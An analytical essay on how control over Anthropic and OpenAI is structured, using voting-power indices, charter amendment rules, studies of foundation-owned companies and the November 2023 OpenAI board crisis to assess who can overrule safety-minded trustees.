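Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power in 1954. A voter's index is the fraction of all the orders in which voters could join a coalition where that voter's arrival creates a majority. Three people, any two of whom form a majority, can join in six orders. The second to join always completes the majority, and each person comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third.

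In Anthropic's general vote, all shares other than the founders' add up to 49.9 percent, so no coalition has a majority without the founders' share. That share has an index of 1, and every other share has an index of 0. The Banzhaf index, which counts how many winning coalitions would lose if a particular member left, gives the same result. Anthropic warned buyers in its October filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ..." put to shareholders.

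The founders would have almost as much power with slightly fewer votes, as long as the other shareholders stayed scattered. For one large holder with a fraction *w* of the votes, where *w* is less than half and countless small holders have the rest, the Shapley-Shubik index is

*w* / (1 − *w*).

At 49.9 percent this comes to 0.996. But if a hostile bidder bought out all the small holders, the bidder could outvote the 49.9 percent holder every time. The last fraction of a percent protects against this by giving the holder a majority.

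### Four of seven, or three of six

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. Each director has one vote, so the trust appears to have a majority, but Zinner notes that the final prospectus requires an additional approval for one of the trust's four seats.

*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting on the October filing, explains how the approval works for one of the trust's four directors, the "designated" director. When the trust nominates this director, or wants to remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to an employee vote. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) similarly describes the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

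Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic and its president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to have only independent directors, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. This exemption allows Amodei to help review the trust's choice of directors.

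To fill the designated seat, the trust needs the consent of either the committee or the employees. If both turned down its candidates, the seat could stay empty. Of the six orders in which the three parties could agree, the trust is decisive in four, and the committee and the employees in one each. The trust therefore has two thirds of the power over the seat, because nobody can take it without the trust's nomination. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

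How much this matters depends on how directors vote. The table gives the Shapley-Shubik index for several possibilities. "General-vote directors" are the three whom the trust doesn't elect.

| Seats filled | How the directors vote | General-vote directors | Trust-elected directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | The three vote together, and so do the trust's four | 0 | 100% |
| Seven | The three vote together, and the trust's four each decide alone | 60% | 10% each |
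| Seven | The three vote together, the trust's other three vote together, and the designated director decides alone | 33% | 33% for the three, 33% for the designated director |
| Six, one trust seat empty | Three against three, and a tied proposal fails | 50% | 50% |
| Six, one trust seat empty | Three against three, and the chief executive breaks ties | 100% | 0 |

A trust that elects a majority of the directors controls the board only if those directors vote together. If the trust's four directors vote independently and the three elected by general vote act as a bloc, the bloc needs only one more vote for a majority. When the bloc and the four independent directors join a coalition one at a time, the bloc is decisive in every order except those where it joins first or last. By this measure, it has 60 percent of the power with 43 percent of the seats.

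These blocs are a simplification. Before the listing, the three directors elected by general vote were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, and Razavi may disagree with the founders. Directors also owe their duty to the company, not to whoever elected them, so a trust-elected director who votes with the founders may agree with them. Trustees who want a particular outcome have to choose directors who share their view, persuade the current directors, or replace them.

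The rows with an empty seat describe a recent situation at Anthropic. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who read the company's charter before the listing, reports that the trust-elected director Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. In late October the trust still hadn't replaced him, which left a board of six, three of them elected by the trust.

Under the Anthropic charter that loops read, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote (the last row of the table). One resignation could therefore take the trust's directors from full control of the board to none, even though the trust had lost no legal rights. Anthropic replaced that charter when it listed, so the tie-break may no longer apply. Without such a rule, a tied proposal fails, because Delaware's default rule requires approval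 by a majority of the directors present at a meeting.

A tie can still favour one side, depending on whether a release needs the board's approval. If it does, three directors can block it by voting no. If management can release a model unless the board stops it, three directors can let the release go ahead by voting against intervention. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus for management to defer to the board on such questions.

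The trust could have avoided the problem by filling the seat quickly, as loops urged. A charter could also prevent it, for example by letting the remaining trust-elected directors cast four votes between them until a replacement arrived. An empty trust seat would then not change the balance of power, and nobody would gain from delaying an appointment.

### One body that appoints every director

OpenAI's arrangement is simpler because the Foundation controls every seat on the company's board while owning only 26 percent of the company, according to Stokel-Walker. Microsoft owns slightly more but appoints no directors. The Foundation has an index of 1 in the election for every seat, and it doesn't need approval from employees or a committee of the company's board.

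The OpenAI Foundation can replace a board that has broken a safety commitment, even if every director resists. Anthropic's trust can replace at most four of seven directors, and if it can't allege misconduct, it needs another party's agreement to replace one of those four. If directors keep their commitments because they can be removed, the Foundation's right is stronger than the trust's.

The Foundation also has a weakness that Anthropic's trust mostly lacks. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, so to dismiss that board they would have to dismiss themselves, probably over a decision they had just voted for. The Foundation's board also chooses its own new members, so the structure gives no outside group a way to correct it. The overlap does not fully apply to Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, or to Paul Christiano,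 an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Dividing the power lets each group check the other. If Anthropic's trust chose badly, the founders would still elect three directors who might resist, and if the founders lost interest in safety, the trust's directors could outvote them. But division carries the opposite risk, that the two groups block each other, as the six-member board shows.

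### What happens when a foundation owns a company

Charities and trusts have controlled large companies for more than a century, so there is some evidence on how the arrangement works. Much of it comes from Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, among others. Economists had reason to expect foundations to supervise managers poorly, because a foundation's directors don't get rich if the company does well.

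Steen Thomsen and colleagues tested this in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) by comparing Danish foundation-owned companies with companies that had other owners. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Roughly 60 percent of them survived for 40 years, compared with roughly 10 percent of the others.

Foundation ownership probably doesn't explain all of that gap. Founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is sound and established, and such a company would be more likely to survive under any owner. The low turnover of managers is also ambiguous, because a foundation may keep a manager out of patience or inattention.

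*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, is more useful for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. They followed 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 and scored each on how separate the foundation was from the company, including whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies that were more separate from their foundations performed better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that this is because people who don't run the business can judge it more objectively, much as an outside owner would.

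By that measure, Anthropic's trustees are well placed, since none of them is a director, and the OpenAI Foundation is too close to the business it oversees. But the study measured profits. A distant foundation might notice a lazy manager but miss a dangerous model, because recognizing one takes technical knowledge and access to the company's tests. Danish foundations also answer to a public regulator, which may explain part of their record.

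Foundations sometimes use their power to replace directors. In October 2025, the foundation behind Novo Nordisk, which held about 77 percent of the votes with about 28 percent of the shares, disagreed with the company's board over how quickly to change the board's membership. The chairman and six other independent directors said they would leave, and the foundation's chairman took over as chairman of the board. The foundation was worried about the company's performance against competitors, so the case shows that a charity will replace a board for commercial reasons. It gives little indication of whether one would do so when the change would reduce the company's earnings.

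The Hershey Trust, which runs a school for needy children in Pennsylvania, tried to give up control of the Hershey chocolate company. It had about 77 percent of the votes, and in July 2002 its trustees announced that they would explore a sale so that the school's money wouldn't all depend on one business. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, offered about $12.5 billion. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to halt the sale, and in September the trustees abandoned it.

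Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later measured the effect on the share price in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). Adjusted for movements in the wider market, the shares rose more than 25 percent on news of the sale and fell nearly 12 percent when the trustees dropped it. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, and they believe the attorney general harmed the children the trust exists to help.

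The trustees owed their duty to the school, and selling was a reasonable way to look after it. The town had relied on the trust to keep the company local, but that was never the trust's main purpose. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar tension because its 26 percent stake pays for its charitable work, so a more profitable OpenAI would let it do more. Anthropic's trust has no such reason to favour a higher share price, since its one share carries no right to profits.

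### Who chooses the trustees

A trust that controls a board is only as independent as its trustees. At Anthropic, the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit, according to Zinner. One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

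The short terms let the trustees drop a colleague who has stopped contributing, without the unpleasantness of a formal removal. But a trustee who wants to confront the company may need colleagues' support to stay on for another year. Longer, non-renewable terms would protect a dissenter better, though they would make it harder to get rid of a poor trustee.

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and that choice has a lasting influence because the trustees choose their own successors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

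Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Christiano, another of the original five, is now at the OpenAI Foundation. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not one for AI safety. That fits the current trustees, who are distinguished but made their names in other fields. Trustees can pick good directors without understanding every safety test themselves, but they would need some way to tell which candidates understand them.

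Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its management, even without owning any stock.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article from a few days before the filing, called the trust opaque because its governing provisions were not public. The prospectus has since disclosed how the trustees are chosen and what approval the designated seat requires.

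A more serious criticism is that the trustees may do very little. They lose no money and make no enemies by doing nothing. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly by electing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

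The trust's record of appointments is the best answer to this criticism. It put Kreps, a software executive, on the board in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, followed in February 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. His appointment gave trust-elected directors a majority about a year ahead of the deadline. Hastings is now the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

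The trustees have used their main power, and their appointees hold positions that matter for safety. Narasimhan has relevant experience from years of getting drugs through strict safety regulation. But all four appointees are business executives whom the founders could easily have picked themselves, and nobody has reported an appointment that the founders opposed. Perhaps the trustees and founders agree about who makes a good director. The trustees' appointees held a majority only until Kreps resigned the following month, and more than five months later the trustees had not restored it.

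## Who can change the rules

Anthropic's charter gives the trust the right to elect directors, but companies can amend their charters. If the founders and investors could remove that right by an ordinary vote, the trustees would keep it only as long as they used it in ways the founders and investors liked.

If nobody could remove the trustees' power to elect directors, the trustees would answer to no one. They choose their own successors, so a foolish or captured group could go on electing directors for as long as the company exists. The rules would also preserve any mistakes the founders made in 2023, when they knew much less about AI.

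### How hard amendment should be

Suppose a company writes a safety commitment into its charter. There is a 30 percent chance that the owners will later want to drop it for money, and dropping it would do $10 billion of harm. There is also a 10 percent chance that the commitment turns out to be a mistake, in which case keeping it would do $10 billion of harm.

If a simple majority can amend the charter, the owners drop the commitment in both cases, and the average loss is $3 billion. If nobody can amend it, the average loss is $1 billion. A supermajority rule, which requires well over half the votes, might block every greedy repeal and half of the sensible ones. The average loss would then be $0.5 billion.

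If the two probabilities are swapped, the simple majority has the lowest expected loss, at $1 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for the supermajority and $3 billion for the permanent rule. A company should make a rule harder to amend the more confident it is that the rule is right.

How much a supermajority protects depends on who holds the votes.

| Who holds the votes | Votes for repeal | 50 percent threshold | 75 percent threshold |
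|---|---|---|---|
| Investors 60 percent, staff who oppose repeal 40 percent | 60 percent | Repealed | Kept |
| One investor 80 percent, staff who oppose repeal 20 percent | 80 percent | Repealed | Repealed |
| Investors 60 percent, a founder who now favours repeal 40 percent | 100 percent | Repealed | Repealed |

Raising the threshold to 75 percent protects the commitment in the first company, because the staff can then block repeal with just over a quarter of the votes. It makes no difference in the second, where one investor can meet either threshold alone. In the third, it gives the founder a veto, which the founder chooses not to use. A charter can limit a dominant investor's power by requiring a separate majority within each group, so that the investor with 80 percent would also need the votes of more than half the staff.

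Shareholders can also vote to change the threshold. *Choosing How to Choose* (Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, 2004) calls a voting rule self-stable if voters using it would not replace it with another. Suppose 60 percent of shareholders want to lower a 75 percent threshold to 50 percent, and the rest want to keep it. The 75 percent rule survives, because 60 percent is too few to change it. But if the company had started with a 50 percent rule, that would have survived too, because only 40 percent would want to raise it. Two companies with identical shareholders can therefore keep different rules indefinitely because they started with different ones.

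If a charter requires a larger vote, such as 75 percent, to repeal a commitment, Delaware law requires the same vote to remove that requirement. Without this rule, a badly drafted charter might let 60 percent of shareholders vote first to remove the 75 percent requirement and then to repeal the commitment. A merger can still get around the requirement by replacing the old charter with a new one. In 1998, Delaware's Supreme Court let preferred shareholders of Avatex vote on such a merger because their charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". If the charter lacks such wording, a special class of shares may lose its rights in a merger it had no separate vote on.

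### When another veto adds nothing

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding veto players generally makes change harder, but only if the new ones want something different from the existing ones.

Suppose a company's safety rules have a strictness of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each party wants them as close as possible to its own ideal. If changing the rules requires consent from both the founders, whose ideal is 5, and the trustees, whose ideal is 7, the rules stay at 6 because any change makes one of them worse off. If the trustees come to prefer 4, both parties would accept anything from 4 to 6. Requiring the employees' consent as well makes no difference if their ideal is 4.5, because they would accept all of those changes too. Tsebelis calls this absorption.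 A company can therefore make its rules look harder to change by requiring approval from people who would accept any change the existing parties accept.

### Leaving the public benefit form

Delaware used to require the approval of two thirds of the shares before a public benefit corporation could become an ordinary company. The legislature removed that requirement in 2020. The board now proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares approves it, as with most charter amendments, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. Because the change is easier to make, investors take less risk in accepting the public benefit form, but everyone else has less reason to rely on it as a promise.

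The board must propose a change before shareholders can vote on it, so whoever controls the board can block it. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent would be enough to win the shareholder vote the statute requires, but the trust's directors could refuse to propose the change if they held a majority of the board and voted together.

A company can give up benefit corporation status quietly, as Elon Musk's xAI did. xAI began in 2023 as a company formed under Nevada's own benefit corporation law. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. For more than a year before the report, outsiders could easily have believed that xAI still had a legal duty to consider the public.

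### Anthropic's override, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first design offered three ways to change the trust's powers, as the company's outside lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust could elect most of the board. A supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees, a provision the lawyers called a "failsafe".

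The failsafe required a supermajority that would rise over time. This fits the calculation above, because a new arrangement probably contains mistakes, while there has been time to fix those in an older one. The lawyers also thought commitment would matter more as the technology grew more powerful. The public got no role, and only the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust's terms.

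AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI developers, criticized the failsafe in its 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The post pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

A follow-up post, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, found almost the opposite in the charter. The trust's special share would last until the trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not take away the holder's powers while the share existed. The company had to give the trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. The post called this reading "crazy" because it left no room for the failsafe.

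The charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, shortly before it went public, was similar. loops found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholder. loops concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. An outsider who read only the charter would have thought the trust much safer than it was.

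The listing changed who could overrule the trust. That September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' special share. As Mowshowitz reads the new structure, the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees, who vote through their Class E stock.

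Outside shareholders lost most of their influence because nothing passes in the general vote without the founders' support. Without the founders' agreement, they could no longer use a failsafe that depended on that vote. To reach a 75 percent threshold, the founders would also need about half of the Class A votes, some of which they already own.

The employees' consent may not be a real check. They work for the founders and own stock, so the outcome they prefer may be close enough to the founders' for absorption to apply. But a vote, unlike a cash bid for shares, lets people who care about safety act on that concern. Suppose overruling the trust would raise the share price by 1 percent. An employee with $10 million of stock would gain $100,000 if the vote passed, and should vote against it if avoiding the added danger is worth more than that to them, as it probably is to some of Anthropic's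 staff.

The trust also lost some power, since it now needs another party's consent to fill one of its seats. Nobody has reported a dispute over this, so the trustees probably accepted it. If they did, this shows that a veto doesn't protect a rule that its holder is willing to change.

Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share expires after their holding company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. Control could become very concentrated before then, because if only three founders remained, any two could cast 50.1 percent of the general vote.

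The trust's share does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Class A shareholders would then hold the general vote. Amazon's and Google's stock generally gains votes when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, so a bidder might assemble a majority and elect three directors, though the trust would still elect the rest. Any further change would be slow because, according to Stokel-Walker, altering the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties.

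### Should anyone be able to overrule the trustees?

The best argument for an override comes from Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that only OpenAI and Anthropic have since given independent people chosen this way power over investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission.

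The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed. In 2022, Unilever bypassed the directors and gave the Israeli company the rights it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. The directors had cost the investors money and ended up with the result they most wanted to prevent, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

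They believe an override would have restrained the directors. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, made the same point about Anthropic's failsafe in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), a few months before the listing. He said trustees don't want to lose their positions, so he would expect them to back off if investors strongly opposed a plan.

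The evidence is thin. Fried and Reiter count three companies, and two of them got into trouble. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value in the months after the announcement, but Unilever also made its unpopular £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer health business during those months. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Unilever defeated the directors without any override because it had kept control of operations and finance, so the case is at least as good a warning that an owner with the right assets can bypass a veto.

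The main objection to an override is that, as Fried predicts, trustees would back off. Suppose overruling the trust would cost the owners $3 billion in lost staff, bad publicity and legal fees. The trustees can then safely insist on a delay that costs the owners $2 billion. But in the earlier release decision, the owners gained $6 billion on average from releasing a model that left owners and public together $14 billion worse off. They would pay $3 billion to overrule trustees who were right to refuse. Trustees who foresee this may never refuse, and nobody outside would learn that the override had influenced them.

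The same override would let owners correct trustees who blocked a harmless model. Owners who consider only their own money will use it against good and bad refusals alike, because both can cost them the same amount. Fried and Reiter accept this trade-off and write that the failsafe makes Anthropic's trustees more likely to do too little.

One remedy is to give the power to overrule the trust to people who can tell a good refusal from a bad one. Anthropic's new arrangement improves on the old one in that respect, because its founders and employees know far more about its models than most investors do, but they also profit from a release. Another remedy is to delay the effect of a vote to overrule the trust. If the delay were a year, shareholders could still remove incompetent trustees, but they would have much less reason to do it just to release one model.

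### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no shareholders who could overrule its decisions. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it promised to limit what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could become $1 billion, and everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

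The Economist reported in 2023, before OpenAI removed its cap on investor returns, that the company had arranged for the cap to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap would double about every four years, and a limit of 100 times the original investment would reach roughly 9,500 times after 25 years.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in areas such as health and education. Investors had good reason to push for a change. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

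OpenAI reversed the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It had talked to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have gone to court. The nonprofit's board could also have vetoed the plan, but had supported it even though it meant giving up the board's own power. The attorneys general were the veto players OpenAI had not chosen, and their involvement probably led to the reversal.

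The October 2025 recapitalisation kept the Foundation's right to appoint every director, subject to conditions the attorneys general negotiated. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants.

The profit cap was removed, so investors and employees now hold ordinary stock with no limit on its return. Altman had said in May that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not with many strong competitors. The Foundation gave up its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

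Whether that was a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Leaving aside the right to extra shares, suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take a total of $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything. If OpenAI eventually has $1 trillion to distribute, the Foundation gets $260 billion under the new arrangement and would have received nothing under the old one. If OpenAI has $5 trillion, the Foundation gets $1.3 trillion instead of the $4 trillion it would have received before. The new arrangement is better for the Foundation if OpenAI distributes less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse if it distributes more. The Foundation gave up the most in the case the cap was meant for, where AI produces more wealth than any company has ever earned.

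OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried told Gioino that he doubts this matters much, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety and the Foundation keeps its veto.

Fried is less sure that the October 2025 terms will last. OpenAI's investors have no failsafe like the one in Anthropic's original design, so they can't vote out the Foundation's directors, but they can refuse to pay a high price for the shares. Fried said that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

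## Legal power against bargaining power: the OpenAI board in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors, and on November 17 it dismissed Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats. Nobody had amended a charter or won a court order, so the directors still had the legal power to refuse.

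### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, people with formal authority can lack real authority because they often know less than their subordinates.

Suppose a board and its managers must choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. If the board has investigated, it picks its own favourite. If only the managers have, they propose their favourite and the board approves it, because picking a different one blindly could be disastrous. If neither has, no project is chosen. If the board learns the facts 20 percent of the time and the managers learn them 90 percent of the time, the board makes the real choice in 20 percent of cases and the managers make it in 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9).

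The board gains by approving those proposals. Suppose its favourite project is worth 100 to it and the managers' favourite is worth 60. If it approves whatever the managers propose when it is uninformed, it gets an average of 63 (0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 60), before the cost of investigating. If it rejected those proposals, it would get 20. If the board investigated more, the managers would have less reason to look for good projects themselves, because they get their way only when the board is uninformed.

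Aghion and Tirole leave resignations out of their basic model because no decision in the model makes a subordinate worse off than doing nothing. They add that quitting becomes important once the boss's choice can impose a large loss on the subordinate. OpenAI's staff faced such a loss in 2023.

### From Friday to Tuesday

OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and they could hire and fire the chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat.

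Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In testimony from October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened after several directors left. The outside directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

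On Friday, November 17, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning. He later called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, a report on the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

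McCauley testified at the same trial that, over the weekend, the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other. The talks were extremely brief, and he believed they ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

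By Monday the board had replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft had announced a new research team led by Altman and Brockman. More than 700 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter saying they would resign and follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board brought them back. Microsoft assured all of OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for them. Fortune (2024) reports that Murati's name was first on the letter and Sutskever's was close behind. Sutskever wrote that day that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

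The employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had offered to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer ran until early December, and Thrive hadn't yet wired the money. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

On Tuesday, Altman proposed returning as chief executive but not as a director, with a new board made up of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Text messages published by GeekWire show him asking Microsoft's executives whether they would accept this. Microsoft's president thought Summers too risky, and Nadella objected to two other possible directors because of their ties to competitors. Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board agreed that day to rehire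 Altman. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in 2024 under scrutiny from antitrust regulators.

The old directors still won some concessions because only the board had the legal authority to reinstate Altman. D'Angelo stayed, Altman was off the board until March 2024, and the new directors commissioned an outside review. Altman told Microsoft's executives that he disliked the arrangement but wanted to save the company.

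### A breakdown of trust

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. OpenAI published only a summary. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024)). It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. According to OpenAI, it also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

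Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and both got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Shear, whom the old board had chosen, had already said that the board did not remove Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety" (Fortune, 2023).

The former directors agree that trust was the problem, but in their accounts trust is hard to separate from safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them. A board that learns about safety tests mainly from its chief executive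 can't oversee safety if it doubts his word. According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". The jury sided with OpenAI, but the lawsuit was about its nonprofit promises and did not settle whether the board was right to dismiss him.

The board's information was also weaker than a 52-page memo suggests. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever hadn't checked her accounts with the other people involved. One section concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever testified that he had thought he knew Altman's position, but later realised he had it only second-hand. The directors had used their formal authority while depending on a subordinate for the facts.

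### When giving in is the better choice

The directors' choice on November 21 can be written as a comparison. Suppose OpenAI with all its staff and a trusted chief executive is worth 100 to the board's mission. If the board gives in, it gets a company worth *Y*. If it refuses, a fraction *s* of the staff leaves and what remains is worth 100(1 − *s*). Those who leave carry on the same work at Microsoft, outside the board's control, and this does harm *h* to the mission if everybody goes. The board should hold out only if

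100(1 − *s*) − *hs* > *Y*.

With *Y* = 60 and *h* = 20, the board should hold out if fewer than a third of the staff would leave. This assumes that every employee is equally useful, regardless of who else stays. Research teams depend on each other, so the third column of the table uses the square of the fraction that remains, which lowers the threshold to a fifth.

| Staff who leave | Value of holding out, staff work independently | Value of holding out, staff depend on each other | Better choice if giving in is worth 60 |
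|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 88 | 79 | Hold out |
| 30 percent | 64 | 43 | Hold out only if staff work independently |
| 50 percent | 40 | 15 | Give in |
| 90 percent | −8 | −17 | Give in |

Two directors could agree about how many people would leave and still disagree about *Y*. Toner's reply to the executives makes sense if a company whose leader the board can't oversee is worse than no company. If *Y* is −20, the board should hold out even if 90 percent would leave. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

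Microsoft's offer made Toner's position much harder to defend. If the same people were going to build the same models under Altman at Microsoft, emptying OpenAI would only have moved the work to a company where the nonprofit had no say, so *h* would have been at least as large as the harm she wanted to avoid.

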